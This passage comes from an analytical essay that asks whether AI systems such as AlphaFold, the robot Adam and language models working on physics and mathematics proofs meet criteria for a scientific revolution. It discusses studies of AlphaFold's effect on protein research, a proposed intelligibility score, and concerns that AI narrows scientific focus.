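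Gregor Mendel's case shows why adoption has to be a separate criterion. His 1866 paper on peas contained a new concept and correct predictions, but biologists mostly ignored it until 1900. If a machine wrote a paper like Mendel's and nobody read it, Anderson and Abrahams would be wrong about the missing mechanism, but no revolution would have happened.

### What people can judge early

Evidence of the machine's own contribution is best in the weeks after a result, when other researchers can examine the prompts, the records of the run and the training data, if the developers release them. Years later the model may no longer exist. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, wants every scientific claim from an AI scientist to come with a record of the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, with human and machine contributions marked separately. OpenAI has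 said little about how its model reached the Yang–Mills proof, so outsiders cannot properly judge how the work was divided between the model and people.

Even a careful reader may not see at once whether a proposal changes any concepts. Planck seems to have missed the conceptual change in his own work in 1900.

Confirmation and adoption usually take longest. Djajadikerta thinks Einstein's special relativity won out over Lorentz's theory because it proved more fruitful over time, leading among other things to E = mc². A theory's early appeal is a poor guide to whether it is right. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, like fruit in a pudding. The model was simple, fitted what physicists knew and drew on a familiar analogy, but it was wrong. A theory can also survive some mistakes. Darwin guessed that the body's cells shed particles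 that carry traits to the offspring, and biologists kept natural selection after they rejected this idea.

### How much of the work was the machine's

People contributed to every result in this debate, if only by building the machine. King sorts systems into six levels according to how much people still do:

| Level | The machine's part | The human part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Calculations and searches that someone requests | Everything from the question to the conclusions |
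| 1 | One limited task, such as analysing data | Defining the task and interpreting the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps including hypotheses | Choosing, approving and stepping in repeatedly |
| 3 | Choosing, running and analysing experiments on a set question | Setting the question, the possible actions and the limits |
| 4 | A research programme, including smaller questions and a report of the results | Setting broad goals, resources and ethical limits |
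| 5 | Finding important problems and creating new concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery itself |

AlphaFold would be at level 1 and the robot Adam at level 3, since Adam's makers chose its question and stocked its freezer. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has a similar scale, based on who controls, carries out and checks the work, and places most current systems at levels where people still verify the results. King treats autonomy and importance separately, so a level 3 system could make a great discovery and a level 5 system could produce only trivial results.

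These levels describe whole systems, whereas a revolution may depend on a single step. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, points out that a short lemma deserves prominent credit if it removes the main obstacle to a theorem. It adds that human checking does not change where an argument came from. That seems right, since Arthur Eddington tested general relativity by measuring starlight in 1919 but is not considered one of its authors.

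*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a project in which an AI agent did most of the work on a piece of physics software. The supervising physicist spent far less time on it but made all the decisive judgements, such as rejecting a calibration patch and identifying the correct formula. The paper argues that a graduate student would have become uneasy about a parameter with the unphysical value of 0.27 and eventually asked what was wrong, but the agent could not. The same unease can start a scientific revolution, because when a theory needs a physically meaningless number to fit the data, that number may be masking an anomaly.

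The paper concludes that credit should depend on who was irreplaceable rather than who did the most work. This is a better rule than counting hours, but a newer agent might be able to make the same judgements next year, and the physicist would then look replaceable even though his or her contribution had not changed. For a historical claim, it is safer to ask who actually took the step.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that researchers declare AI contributions to a paper by category, from suggesting hypotheses to helping with the writing. For a claimed revolution, the list would also need to cover who chose the question and who decided which accepted belief to doubt. In the gluon work, physicists did both, and the language models' decisive contribution was limited to finding the short formula.

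### Could a black-box predictor cause a revolution?

AlphaFold 2 is the hardest case for these criteria because it has greatly affected a science without offering it a theory. Its database contains predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and its developer, Google DeepMind (2025), counts more than 35,000 papers that cite it. But Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold 2 does not explain the physics of folding or the path a protein takes to its final shape, and many researchers consider the folding problem unsolved.

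Shalyt and colleagues argue that a paradigm shift requires a crisis in the underlying theory. A black-box predictor has no explicit theory, so it cannot have a crisis and "can only be re-optimized". They leave open whether an enormous gain in predictive power might still count as a paradigm shift.

They are right about predictors, but a predictor could still cause a crisis among scientists. According to quantum mechanics, nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. If a neural network did so reliably, physicists would face a crisis even if they could not read a single rule in it. The network's success would be an anomaly, like Roentgen's glowing screen, and physicists would still need a new theory to explain it.

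AlphaFold did nothing of this kind, because its success supports what biologists already believed, that a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape. It could still change their standards. Biologists might stop asking how proteins fold once they can look up the resulting shape, much as chemists dropped one of their questions after Lavoisier. Shalyt and colleagues think that some systems may be too complex for any simple theory, in which case an accurate predictor would be the best anyone could do. If biologists came to accept this about folding, a black box would have changed the standards of their field. But many still call the problem unsolved, so they evidently have not accepted it.

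Kaiser and colleagues go further and think such programs have already caused a crisis in science. This "oracular crisis", as they call it, comes from comparing what the programs can do with what scientists can do, rather than from data that contradict a theory. That is far from what Kuhn meant by a crisis, because biologists who use AlphaFold have not lost a theory they used to trust.

### What AlphaFold changed in biology

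Laboratories deposit the protein structures they determine in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so researchers can measure what changed after AlphaFold 2 came out in 2021. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate. They seem to have used AlphaFold's predictions to help with experiments, not to replace them. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early drug development showed no such shift.

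Economists and biologists disagree about whether laboratories began studying less familiar proteins after AlphaFold 2. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, divided proteins into groups with similar sequences and counted a structure as novel if nobody had worked on its group before. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold 2 the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold gives confident predictions.

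*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, before and after its release. For a protein with full coverage, deposits rose by 41 percent, and further work on proteins with a known structure rose by 64 percent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with entirely new folds became less common.

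These results conflict less than they seem to. If laboratories shifted their effort from other proteins to well-predicted ones, there could be a 41 percent rise for well-predicted proteins without any rise in the total. The two studies also measure novelty differently. A protein whose sequence half matches that of a known one could count as novel under Sun and colleagues' method and still be close to existing knowledge by Mohnen and Gans's distance measure.

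Google DeepMind reports that AlphaFold's users submit over 40 percent more novel protein structures, but the study it cites, by Innovation Growth Lab (2025), describes its results as associations. Biologists who have already chosen to study an unfamiliar protein have more reason to use AlphaFold, so some of the difference may come from who uses it.

AlphaFold has therefore influenced which proteins biologists study and how they study them. These measurements do not assess whether it has changed what biologists mean by a protein or what they accept as an explanation.

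### A number for intelligibility

Kaiser and colleagues propose a measure of how far a mathematical theory is from being a black box:

I = 1 − N_E/N_O

N_O is the number of variables that stand for something in the world, such as mass. N_E is the number of constants that someone has to measure or fit. The highest possible score is 1.

| Relation | Variables | Constants | I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
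| Newton's second law, F = ma | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Newton's law of gravitation, F = GMm/r² | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Einstein's E = mc² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2 | about 4,000 | about −2,000 |

AlphaFold's two variables are the sequence and the structure. The estimate of 4,000 constants comes from about 2,000 layers, each with two sets of numbers that training adjusts, so the score is 1 − 4,000/2 = −1,999. Elsewhere, the same paper gives about 2,000 constants, which would make the score about −1,000.

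The score depends on the choice of units. Physicists often use units in which the speed of light is 1. E = mc² then becomes E = m, and its score rises from 1/2 to 1, although the physics is the same. Kaiser and colleagues allow for this by ignoring any difference that would disappear if either count changed by one, and they treat all their listed relations that score above −1 as equally intelligible. The measure therefore cannot distinguish E = mc² from Moore's law, an observed trend in the number of transistors on a chip, which also scores 1/2.

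A more serious weakness is that the method counts layers, so a set of numbers counts as a single constant whether it contains ten numbers or ten million. A simple network with two variables and one hidden layer scores −1, just inside the range that the paper calls highly intelligible. Yet such a network can have a billion adjustable numbers, and nobody could read a theory in them.

A high score does not make a formula revolutionary either. Planck's radiation formula has three variables (energy, frequency and temperature) and two constants, so it scores 1/3. It scored the same in October 1900, years before it became part of a revolution. The measure is best used as a rough filter for results that physicists can debate. The dark-matter formula, with four variables and seven constants, is such a result and scores −3/4. AlphaFold is not, as its score correctly indicates.

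### Does AI entrench paradigms?

A machine would answer Anderson and Abrahams's objection by writing a new theory, but not by changing how scientists work, though both are important. Tools can also lead people to start revolutions more or less often. The worry is that AI will keep scientists inside the paradigms they already have.

The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They collected 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025, and trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which ones used AI. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

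To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They then measured the distance from the center of a batch of papers to the farthest paper in it. This distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, where they work in parallel without building on one another's work.

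The study is good evidence that AI research has been somewhat more concentrated than other research, but its abstract makes the broader claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. The 5 percent figure is a comparison of AI papers with other papers, not a measure of how much science as a whole has narrowed. Fewer than one paper in a hundred involves AI, so the overall effect could hardly have been large. Some of the measured similarity among AI papers may also come from wording, since their abstracts describe similar methods. The researchers say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data come from before language models, which many more scientists now use.

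Narrow research is not necessarily bad for revolutions, since detailed normal science turned up Mercury's 43-arcsecond anomaly. The lower engagement between papers is more worrying, because other researchers have to take up an anomaly before it can lead to a revolution.

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, wrote *The Industrialization of Research*, with its warning that paradigm shifts may become rarer. His reason is that developers optimise AI systems to work within existing frameworks, and he describes several ways in which a science that relies on them could suffer:

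- Large programmes may decide which questions get asked. His example is the Genesis Mission, with which the US Department of Energy hopes to double scientific productivity in ten years. Research outside its priorities could become slower and harder to fund.
- If the same underlying model proposes a hypothesis, analyses the data and checks the result, its mistakes may go unnoticed at every stage. Developers may then train the next model on those results.
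- Reviewers may have too many papers to read, and so miss the few that matter.

Djajadikerta calls the likely result "hypernormal science". He adds that automated research systems often judge their own ideas by simulated peer review or by agreement with established results, and a revolutionary idea would do badly on both.

Part of Jeannot's conclusion depends on what "rarer" means. If AI multiplies ordinary papers by ten, revolutions could make up a smaller share of science while happening as often as before. His point about reviewers is stronger, because it explains how people could overlook a new idea that they would once have noticed. Scientists were also becoming more cautious before AlphaFold, at least in structural biology, where the share of novel proteins was already falling.

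Sun and colleagues reply, more usefully, that the effect depends on where a tool helps most. Suppose a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of success with a familiar protein and a 5 percent chance with an unfamiliar one. A tool that raises these chances to 60 and 15 percent makes success 1.2 times as likely with the familiar protein but three times as likely with the unfamiliar one, so risky work becomes more attractive. They call such a tool "frontier-expanding", and one that mostly improves the odds for familiar proteins "data-reinforcing".

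One study suggests that AlphaFold expands the frontier. Mohnen and Gans find the opposite, and the effect they find may also feed back into later models, because today's experiments supply their training data. If laboratories determine fewer new folds, those models will have less to learn from in the areas where biologists know least. The evidence does not yet show which effect is larger, but both studies treat entrenchment as dependent on the tool and on its users' choices, which funders and developers can change.

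### Six cases scored

The table applies the five criteria to six cases. A single proposal has to meet all five to count as a revolution, so successes from different cases can't be combined. AlphaFold has had the most effect on a field, but it has no theory for the field to adopt. None of the six cases clearly introduces new concepts or standards, and more computing power or longer proofs would not by themselves change that.

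| Case | New concepts or standards | New prediction confirmed | Machine took the decisive step | Answer not in its data or design | Field reorganised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam's yeast genes | No | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, within a model people wrote | Yes, for twelve hypotheses | No |
| AI-Newton's mechanics | Concepts, but known ones | No | Partly | Partly, since people supplied templates | No |
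| Forces in dusty plasma | No, but a possible anomaly | Not yet | Partly | Yes | No |
| Gluon formula | No | No, the collisions are unobservable | Yes for the formula, no for the question | Yes | No |
| Yang–Mills proof | No | No, it concerns an existing theory | Probably, but OpenAI has released few details | Yes, though it uses earlier work | Too early to say |
| AlphaFold 2 | Perhaps standards | Yes, for many structures | Partly, since people set the problem | Yes, for unfamiliar proteins | Partly |
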